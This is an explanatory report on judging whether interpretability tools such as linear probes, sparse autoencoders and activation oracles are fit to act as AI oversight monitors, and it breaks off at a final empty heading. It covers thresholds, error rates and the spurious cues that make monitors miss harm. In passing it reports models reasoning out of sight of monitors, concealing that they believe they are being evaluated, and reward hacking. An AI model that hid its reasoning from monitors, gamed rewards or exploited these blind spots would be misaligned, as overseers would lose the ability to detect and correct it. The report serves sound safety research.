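# Fitness-for-purpose requirements for interpretability tools in high-stakes AI oversight

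## How interpretability tools become monitors

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Its tools include methods for detecting concepts, such as deception or harmful intent, in the numbers a language model computes along the way. AI developers now use some of these tools for oversight. A *monitor* scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity while the model is in use, and a high score triggers a response, such as blocking a reply or sending it to a human reviewer. Developers can also cite the tools in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A tool's fitness for either job depends on how often it errs, on which cases, and with what consequences.

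### Activations and concept representations

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it. These lists are the model's *activations*. If each list has *d* numbers, the activations at one layer for a text of *n* tokens form a table with *n* rows and *d* columns. A model with 40 layers and 4,000 numbers per list produces 320 million numbers for a text of 2,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to a human reader.

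A single number in the list rarely stands for one concept, such as deception. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several companies and universities, describes how single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of feature at once. Researchers therefore look for a *concept representation* spread across many of the numbers: a direction, a feature or a small classifier that they take to stand for a human concept. They can start from a concept and search for the part of the network that matches it, or break the network's activity into parts and then work out what each part does.

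A *probe* starts from the concept. To build one for harmful intent, a developer collects texts, labels each one harmful (1) or harmless (0), runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. The simplest kind, the linear probe, dates from work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. It has one weight for each number in an activation **x**, plus a constant *b*, and its score is

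score = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product **w** · **x** is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Adding *b* gives the total, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a score between 0 and 1. For a toy activation of two numbers, **x** = (1.5, 0.5), with **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which for a text with label *y* and score *p* is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. This penalty is small when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label. Although the score looks like a probability, training does not guarantee that 82 of every 100 texts scoring 0.82 in real use will be harmful.

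A *difference-in-means direction* needs the same labelled texts and even less machinery. The developer averages the activations of the harmful texts, averages those of the harmless texts, and subtracts the second average from the first:

**v** = mean(**x** | harmful) − mean(**x** | harmless).

The score of a new activation is **v** · **x**, which is high when the activation lies far in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. The method needs no optimisation, so it works with few examples. Its weakness is that it ignores how the activation's components vary within each group. If a component varies widely for reasons unrelated to harm, a trained probe can learn to give it little weight, but the difference in means makes no such adjustment.

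A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks the activity into parts first. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a handful of active features from a large learned dictionary, and then rebuilds the activation from those features:

encoding: **f** = ReLU(W_enc (**x** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

decoding: **x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector **f** has one entry per feature, often many times more entries than **x** has numbers, and each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. In the standard version, training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, whose strength λ the developer sets, pushes most features to zero for any given token. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards, a person or, more often nowadays, another language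 model looks at the texts on which feature *i* is active and writes a label for it, perhaps "instructions for bypassing a lock". A monitor can then use *f*ᵢ as its score for that concept. This saves the work of labelling thousands of texts, but it adds the risks that the label describes the feature badly and that the concept the developer cares about has no feature of its own.

Newer tools produce text instead of a score. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) train a language model to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural language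 autoencoders*).

### From token scores to an alert

Probes, directions and SAE features can all score every token, but a monitor has to make one decision per exchange (a user's message and the model's reply, or in some systems the message alone). Its designers therefore have to choose a rule for pooling the token scores into one.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares a range of pooling rules for probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An invented example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose that an exchange has 10,000 tokens and that the probe's raw score, before the sigmoid, is −2 for an ordinary token and +4 for a suspicious one. The monitor raises an alert when the pooled score is above 0, which corresponds to 0.5 after the sigmoid. One exchange contains a harmful passage of 50 consecutive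 tokens. A second exchange is harmless but contains a single stray token that scores +4.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage of 50 tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.97 (missed) | −2.00 (no alert) |
| Highest single token | 4.00 (alert) | 4.00 (false alarm) |
| Highest moving average | 4.00 (alert) | 1.00 (false alarm) |
| Highest mean of any 10 adjacent tokens | 4.00 (alert) | −1.40 (no alert) |

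The mean misses the harmful passage because 9,950 ordinary tokens dilute its score. Taking the highest token score fixes that, but raises an alert whenever one token misfires. The moving average here gives equal weight to the current token and the running average so far, a setting Kramár and colleagues took from earlier work, and a single high-scoring token still pushes it over the threshold. Only the ten-token window classifies both exchanges correctly. It would do worse on a request spread thinly over a long conversation, with no ten suspicious tokens in a row, so the table doesn't show that it should be used everywhere.

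In *attention pooling*, the probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts, and the pooled score is the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues found that this method raised too many alerts on long inputs. They built one variant that takes the highest value over all tokens, and another that computes the attention-weighted average inside each ten-token window and keeps the highest average.

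After pooling, the monitor compares the exchange's score with a *threshold*, usually written τ, and raises an alert if the score is higher. No value of τ is correct in itself, because a lower one catches more harm but also interrupts more innocent people. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of missed harm and false alarms on validation examples, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They then measured the errors on test sets that differed from the validation data. Tuning the threshold on the test data would have made the error rates look better than a user of the monitor could expect.

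A *cascade* uses two thresholds. Exchanges that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one raise an alert, and those in between go to a slower and more expensive monitor, typically a language model instructed to judge whether the text is harmful. The probe screens every exchange because it adds little computation. The monitored model already computes its activations in order to answer, and a linear probe on lists of 4,000 numbers adds only about 4,000 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of what the model performs. Having a second language model read every exchange could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first.

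### Counting the errors

Consider a service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are truly harmful. A monitor runs on all of them with a fixed threshold and produces these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that raise no alert (10 out of 100, or 10%). Many papers instead report *recall*, which is one minus the miss rate (here 90%). The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless exchanges that raise an alert (9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of alerts raised by harmful exchanges (90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%).

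The first two figures would be respectable in most research papers. The third means that a reviewer who opens every alert finds about 111 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Precision is low because it depends on the *base rate*, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, which here is one in ten thousand. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless exchanges, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of almost 99%.

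All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

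Even with an AUROC of 0.99, the average harmful exchange on this service ranks below 9,999 harmless ones. The AUROC also doesn't show where the errors fall. One monitor could score 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges above all the harmless ones and the last harmful exchange below them all, while another could place all 100 just beneath the top 1% of harmless exchanges. Both would have an AUROC of 0.99, but if the reviewers can handle 1,000 false alarms a day, the first would catch 99 harmful exchanges and the second would catch none. Someone deciding whether to deploy a monitor can therefore reasonably use the AUROC to discard bad candidates, but it is a poor way to choose among the good ones.

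### Why developers want monitors that read activations

A monitor can work without activations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical way to monitor an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. Another language model reviews the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text the agent produces while planning them. This text has been very useful to developers because a model that writes out a plan to cheat before cheating is fairly easy to catch.

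The arrangement works only as long as models write out the reasoning that matters, and evidence from late 2026 indicates that they now do more of it internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. The post also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

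An interpretability team has an interest in concluding that interpretability is needed, but AISI's researchers, who test models from outside the companies, found much the same. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in AISI's tests of frontier models before release. They report that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI does not dispute that its own model has become harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card (the safety document that accompanied the model), in which OpenAI says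 it takes the decrease in monitorability "very seriously". In the card, OpenAI treats the model's underlying alignment as the main defence and monitoring as an extra layer of protection.

Activations are the obvious next place to look, because whatever a model works out without writing it down must still pass through them. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A monitor that reviews only text has little evidence to use in such cases. But the fact that the activations carry the information in some form does not establish that a particular probe, at one layer and with one threshold, will detect it. Evidence that written reasoning is getting worse means that a good activation monitor would be more useful, but it does not show that activation monitors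 are good.

Google and OpenAI both report using probes for monitoring, although the gap has not closed. At Google, Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring system, beneath a reviewer built on a language model. Anthropic's position is less clear. Lindsey writes that the loss of monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly, but this describes a priority rather than a running system. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, compares Anthropic's probes with Google's and reports that Anthropic's use all of the model's layers, cover both the user's message and the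 reply, and target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The digest calls probes in general a "deployed component of frontier model safety infrastructure", but this second-hand statement is weaker evidence of deployment at Anthropic than Google's and OpenAI's accounts of their own systems.

### A readable concept and a reliable reading

Most interpretability papers aim to show that a concept can be read from activations. For example, a paper might show that a probe separates deceptive from honest texts on held-out examples, or that an SAE feature activates on descriptions of fraud. A paper can show this without addressing whether the reading will be right in use, which is what someone who has to rely on a monitor needs to know.

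Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations in activations, not causal variables. If the harmful training examples all came from internet forums and the harmless ones from software manuals, a probe could separate them perfectly by responding to the style of forum posts. Its test score would be excellent as long as the test examples came from the same two sources.

A tool can also fail in the opposite way, by not reporting a concept that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies the kind of oracle that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, and distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can turn that concept into the intended answer. Some fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for specific concepts. If an operator asks such an oracle about one of those concepts, a reassuring answer reflects the oracle's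 blind spot and is not evidence about the model.

Even without a blind spot, the quality of a reading depends on the tool's design. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, averages over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of those positions contributed mostly noise. Their revised version, which largely discards them, brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The activations had already contained this information, but users of the earlier lens could not tell from its output which readings the noise had spoiled.

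## Stating the use and setting numerical requirements

A tool is fit for purpose if it works well enough for one stated use, but it can still be unfit for another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's individual neurons could replace trained detectors. The neurons usually recognised harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which counts against using them to block replies. But they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An auditor can check each suggestion before acting on it, so a fairly high error rate does little damage.

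Anyone who plans to rely on a tool should therefore write down its *intended use* before testing it. The statement should specify the decision that the tool's output will inform, the population of cases, the response to an alert, and how serious each kind of error would be. "Detect deception" is too vague because it includes none of this information. A more useful statement is "Score every exchange on this service and send the 1,000 most suspicious each day to reviewers, who can suspend the account", which covers the first three items and makes it possible to estimate the fourth.

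### Four uses and what each one needs

A use may require four properties besides low error rates. *Calibration* is agreement between a tool's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Coverage* is the range of harms, contexts and concepts within which tests have shown the tool detects what it should. *Shift detection* is identifying when the data in use differ from the data used to build or test the tool. *Adversarial robustness* is how well the tool keeps working when someone, or the monitored model itself, tries to make it fail.

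OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, and the two place different demands on a detector. When a monitor blocks in real time, its alert stops a reply or an agent's action before any human review. Taylor and colleagues describe real-time blocking as a core approach to overseeing agents. A miss usually does more damage than a false alarm, but false alarms are so much more common that they often determine whether a developer can run the monitor at all. On the service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would interrupt 9,999 harmless exchanges daily.

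Calibration matters little for blocking, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Robustness matters a great deal, because an attacker learns at once that an attempt has failed and can rephrase it and try again. Since no person reads the blocked exchanges, a change in traffic could also double the error rates without anyone noticing. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* adds that the monitor must use little enough compute to run on every query.

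A monitor that selects exchanges for review leaves the decision to a person or a more capable model. In OpenAI's internal system, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response sit above the probes and the model-based reviewer. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. By then the agent has already acted, so the review can only limit damage or prevent a repetition. False alarms take up reviewers' time, and once the queue is full they also crowd out real cases. Calibrated scores let a manager predict how many alerts will be real and put the most probable ones first. Reviewers will soon notice if a change in traffic causes many more false alarms, but they won't notice a rise in misses, because missed cases never reach them.

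An investigator who examines a model before release or after an incident needs leads. A false lead wastes a few hours, and a missed one may still be found another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find leads, then checked the findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the autoencoders did better than agents with the baseline methods. For this kind of work, a tool's ability to reveal concepts nobody thought to look for is more useful than a precisely known error rate. Robustness becomes important if the model may have learned to disguise its activations.

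Supporting a claim that something is absent is the most demanding use. A developer might want to claim that no agent has sabotaged the company's safety research. The evidence is that the monitor raised no alerts, and this evidence is only as strong as the monitor's recall. If a monitor misses 10% of incidents and the misses are independent, one incident has a 10% chance of passing without an alert, and two have a 1% chance of both passing. But misses are rarely independent. If the monitor cannot detect one method of sabotage, even a hundred incidents using that method will raise no alerts.

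Such a result is easy to misread, as OpenAI's figures for its coding agents show. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task) over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The false alarm rate at that level is therefore extremely low, but the miss rate remains unknown, because a monitor that never raised a top-severity alert under any circumstances would have produced the same record. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators inside a company test the missing steps as separate claims, including that monitors run in every internal deployment context, that they would detect any *rogue internal deployment*, and that the monitors themselves are trusted.

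The table lists what each of the four uses requires. Its ratings are judgements based on the consequences described above, and an unusual deployment could change them.

| Use | Costliest error | Calibration | Coverage | Shift detection | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking in real time | False alarms in total, a miss individually | Low | High for the harms it is meant to block | High, as nobody reads the blocked cases | High, as attackers can retry at once |
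| Selecting exchanges for review | False alarms once the queue is full | Medium to high | High for the harms under review | Medium for false alarms, high for misses | Medium to high |
| Giving an investigator leads | A false lead that uses up much time | Low | Broad, but gaps are tolerable | Low | Low, unless the model may hide its activity |
| Supporting a claim of absence | A miss | High if the claim includes a probability | Very high, for every form of the harm | Very high | Very high |

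One probe can serve more than one of these uses. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the measure that training rewards without doing the task properly, for instance by copying an answer key. Goodfire suggests pausing a training run when the probe detects cheating, and also using the probe to find broken tasks that encourage cheating. The same threshold is unlikely to suit both uses, because a false alarm stops an expensive run in the first but only takes a few minutes of an engineer's time in the second.

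### From a review budget to a false alarm limit

For a monitor that selects exchanges for review, the number of alerts the reviewers can read gives a numerical requirement almost directly. If π is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

The numerator is the share of all exchanges that are harmful and raise an alert, and the denominator is the share that raise an alert for any reason. For the invented service, π is 0.0001. In the next table, recall is fixed at 90%, so the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges each day, and only the false alarm rate varies.

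| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Total alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.091% | 910 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% |

Suppose the reviewers can read 1,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work, or a full day for ten or eleven people. At 90% recall, 90 of the alerts will be real, so at most 910 can be false. With 999,900 harmless exchanges a day, that is a false alarm rate of 0.091%. The requirement is then a recall of at least 90% and a false alarm rate of at most 0.091%, measured on traffic like the service's own. A monitor that just meets this requirement will still send reviewers about ten harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

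The limit would be very different for a common event. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the task attempts it examined, across three open-weight models and three benchmarks. At a base rate of 50%, the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 99%, as on the evenly split test set described earlier. A developer who assumed the same precision when searching for rare misuse would overestimate it by a factor of about 100.

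The limit applies to the whole system, so the probe does not have to meet it alone. In a cascade, a probe with a 1% false alarm rate could pass its 10,089 alerts to a language model, which would have to clear at least 9,089 of the 9,999 harmless exchanges (91%) without clearing the harmful ones. If the model recognised 95% of the 90 harmful exchanges, the system would catch 85 or 86 and miss the recall requirement, even though each stage looked good by itself.

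### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The table above held recall fixed. To reduce false alarms without losing recall, a developer must build a better monitor. Raising the threshold on the existing monitor also reduces false alarms, but makes it miss more harmful exchanges. To see how many, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the monitor catches 90% of harm at a 1% false alarm rate, the centres of the two curves must be 3.61 standard deviations apart. The monitor's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one, is then 0.995.

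When the operator raises the threshold until the service produces 1,000 alerts a day, the monitor catches 69 of the 100 harmful exchanges, even though most readers of a research paper would consider 0.995 an excellent result. The figure of 69 assumes that scores follow bell curves. Real scores don't follow them exactly, and departures matter most in the extreme tail, where this threshold lies. The true figure could be much higher or lower, so the developer has to measure recall at this threshold.

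The AUROC alone gives almost no guarantee there, because the curve it summarises runs across all false alarm rates, and those below 0.091% take up less than a thousandth of its width. Since recall can only rise as the false alarm rate rises,

recall at *F* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / *F*.

For this formula to guarantee 90% recall at a false alarm rate of 0.091%, the AUROC would have to be at least 0.99991.

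Other summary scores have the same weakness. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases that raise no alert. With recall at 90%, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% raises this product only from 0.891 to 0.899. The same change reduces the alerts reviewers receive from 10,089 a day to about 1,000. The product is reasonable for comparing how monitorable different models are, but it can't replace a limit on false alarms.

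A developer should therefore ask for recall at the stated false alarm rate, and for enough harmless test cases to measure a rate that low. On 1,000 harmless exchanges, a monitor exactly at the limit would raise about one false alarm, and a monitor over the limit would quite often raise none. If a monitor raises no false alarms on about 3,300 randomly chosen harmless exchanges, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.091%. If the true rate is only just below the limit, confirming that requires a test many times larger.

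### Choosing a threshold by weighting errors

A monitor that blocks replies automatically has no review queue to set its limit. Its developer has to decide how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm. If a miss costs *C*ₘ and a false alarm costs *C*f, the average cost per exchange is

π*C*ₘ*M* + (1 − π)*C*f*F*,

where *M* is the miss rate. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total. Doubling both costs leaves it unchanged, so only their ratio matters.

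Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the miss rate a weight of 5, and the false-alarm rate on "hard negatives" a weight of 2. Hard negatives are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a request to check code for vulnerabilities. The researchers explain that real attacks are very rare and that a monitor should almost never flag an ordinary request, but that flagging an occasional hard negative is acceptable.

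On the invented service, these weights make one miss count as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. Harmful requests are so rare there that one additional miss raises the miss rate by a whole percentage point, while one additional false alarm raises the false alarm rate by only 0.0001 of a point. A false alarm would count ten times as much as a miss if harmful and harmless requests were equally common. With the same weights, one miss would count as much as 100 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and as much as 10,000 at 1 in 100,000. A developer who copies the weights to a service with a different base rate therefore changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, perhaps without realising it.

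The weight of 2 also has less effect than it appears to, because it was used only in the score for comparing methods on the test data. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold and chose among 100 training runs of each probe using validation data that contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks. The training data did include hard negatives, but nothing in the choice of threshold directly protected security professionals from false alarms. A service with many such customers would need to include their requests in the validation data, and probably give them a higher weight.

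The next table applies several rules to the bell-curve monitor from the previous section. The last column gives the number of extra false alarms the operator would have to accept, at each threshold, to catch one more harmful exchange.

| Rule for setting the threshold | False alarms a day | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of harm | 9,999 | 90 | 1,500 |
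| Weights of 50 and 5 | 7,300 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Weights of 50 and 1 | 1,900 | 76 | 200 |
| No more than 1,000 alerts a day | 931 | 69 | 90 |

DeepMind's weights would produce more than seven times as many alerts as the reviewers could read. DeepMind did not choose the weights for this service or for a team of human reviewers, so the excess isn't a fault in them. A developer who takes a threshold from a published paper also adopts that paper's assumptions about what follows an alert.

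### The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

A critic could say that these requirements are falsely precise because they depend on a guess about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Nobody knows whether missing a request for help with a cyberattack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms or 200.

DeepMind's own account partly supports the critic. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding that the lower weight led to extremely high miss rates. An early automated search for better probe designs weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as misses and used the worst weighted error instead of the average. The choice of weights affected which method had the lower weighted error. DeepMind compared its selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the requests. Although Gemini made the same mistakes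 in both comparisons, its weighted error was slightly lower than the probe's when misses had a weight of 5 and higher when they had a weight of 1.

Every threshold implies a weighting of missed harms against reviewer time, whether or not anyone writes it down. The last column of the table shows this for the bell-curve monitor. An operator who stops at 1,000 alerts a day without considering this trade-off is declining to read the roughly 90 extra alerts it would take to catch one more harmful exchange. At five minutes an alert, that values the catch at less than seven and a half hours of a reviewer's time. If the harm is help with a serious cyberattack, few people would defend that valuation once they had seen it, and the sensible response would be to hire more reviewers or build a better monitor. Leaving a probe at its default threshold of 0.5 also implies a weighting that nobody has chosen.

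This reply shows that a developer can't avoid the judgement by declining to state it, but it doesn't show that any particular ratio is right. The review budget is a fact about staffing, and a developer can estimate the base rate, but how much worse a miss is than a false alarm remains a judgement. A developer can limit the influence of that judgement by testing a range of ratios. If a monitor is acceptable whether a miss counts as 200 false alarms or as 2,000, the exact ratio hardly matters. If the verdict changes within that range, the people who approve the deployment need to know that they are deciding a question of values as well as a technical one.

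A weighted sum also isn't always the right form for a requirement. It gives the 1,001st alert the same weight as the first, even if reviewers can read only 1,000. A hard limit fits that case better. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard cutoffs on false alarm rates, but found them too confusing because the score jumped when a monitor crossed the cutoff. Such jumps are a drawback when comparing dozens of probe designs, but they matter much less when deciding whether one finished monitor may go into service, because that decision is pass or fail.

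Setting the numbers in advance also prevents a developer from moving the requirement to wherever the monitor performs well. An extremely high miss rate is still a good reason to reconsider a weight, and DeepMind published the results under both weightings, so readers can judge the change. But a developer who revises a requirement after seeing the test results should test the monitor again on new data.

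## Checking that the tool detects the intended concept

Limits on misses and false alarms can only be checked on a labelled test set, and a monitor can meet them there without detecting the concept the labels name. The probe that responded to the style of forum posts was one example. Alarming words are an equally misleading cue, because people ask how to kill a frozen computer program and describe real crimes in mild language.

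### How a probe learns the wrong thing

Suppose every harmful text in the training set contains an alarming word and no harmless text does. Labelling the texts by harmfulness or by the presence of an alarming word then gives identical labels. The total cross-entropy that training minimises is therefore the same in both cases, so both sets of labels produce the same probe. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the two concepts, and neither will a test set in which the labels still coincide.

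*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when two concepts always coincide in its training data. In the paper's game, a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true value on ally trials only and tested it on rival trials. On a model trained by trial and error to play the game, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, but an observer who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

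Public datasets of harmful requests contain similar coincidences. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but recognised between 0 and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from another source. This is possibly because the harmful training texts were mostly questions, while the harmless ones, like the HarmBench requests, were mostly commands.

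### Agreeing on the label and measuring its errors

Checking can start before anyone trains a probe. Two people label the same sample independently from a written definition, and the developer compares their labels. Raw agreement flatters the definition because two people guessing at random would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance.

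*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded scores of 4 to 7 as ambiguous. Two people then labelled each text in a sample of 20 from each of six test sets, and their labels matched on 77.6% of the texts. If each person called half the texts high-stakes, κ is about 0.55, which is moderate at best given that the hardest cases had already been removed. On one set of multilingual prompts, where cultural background often matters, agreement was only 58%. With so few texts, that figure is uncertain by about 21 percentage points, but the labellers may not share a concept of high stakes for those prompts.

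People agreed with GPT-4o more often (86.7%) than with each other. This is some reassurance that its labels weren't unusual, although agreement can't reveal an error that all the labellers share. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned its particular interpretation of high stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

Even rare label errors matter when the limit on false alarms is strict. Let *e* be the share of test cases labelled harmless that are in fact harmful. A monitor with recall *R* and false alarm rate *F* will then appear to have a false alarm rate of

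(1 − *e*)*F* + *eR*.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong in its collection of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, taking Claude Fable 5's judgement as correct. Suppose that 0.74% of the examples labelled harmless in the invented service's test set were actually harmful. A monitor that exactly met the service's requirements (90% recall and a 0.091% false alarm rate) would appear to have a false alarm rate of 0.76%, about eight times the limit. Nearly nine in ten of those apparent false alarms would be correct detections of mislabelled examples.

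The service's own traffic would be a better test set for false positives, even without labels. Only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, so treating them all as harmless gives a measured false-positive rate of 0.10%, which is a tenth too high. Reading the exchanges that raise alerts would remove most of that error with little work. Unlabelled traffic doesn't help measure recall, which requires a set of cases known to be harmful. If 5% of that set is really harmless, a perfect monitor will seem to miss 5% of the harmful cases.

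### Test cases that separate the concept from its cues

Once the labels are sound, the developer can look for cues that accompany them. For alarming wording, the test set needs all four kinds of case:

| | Alarming wording | Mild wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | "What could I put in her tea so she sleeps until Monday?" |
| Harmless | "How do I kill a Python process?" | "How do I bake bread?" |

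A test set with only the top-left and bottom-right cells can't show whether the tool detects harm or just alarming words. The developer should also report the error rate for each cell, because an average can hide a complete failure in a cell with few examples.

Wang and colleagues used this approach to find out what their probes had learned. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the same requests into other forms, accuracy rose to 83 to 100%, which suggests that sentence form was the main cue. The probes also responded to vocabulary, misclassifying 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

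Other cues are harder to guess. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suspected that published lie detectors were detecting whether a model had followed its instructions, since models are trained to be honest and a lie usually breaks that rule. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is false but in the right format. On tests of this kind, all but one of the published probes had an AUROC below 0.5, and the exception scored zero on another of their tests.

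The same researchers then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. It scored a perfect 1.000 on all three of their tests for misleading cues. They had designed the training data to achieve this, so a separate test is more informative. In that test, Llama 3.3 70B played characters such as a flat-earther, and the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

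Passing such tests rules out only the cues they cover. On another model, Gemma 4, one older probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for misleading cues but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the role-play test, so it must have been responding to some other cue. Looking at which words raise a probe's score can suggest what such cues might be. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that the words with the highest scores on its harmfulness probes included "say", "top" and "stopped", alongside many relevant ones.

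### Comparisons with simpler classifiers

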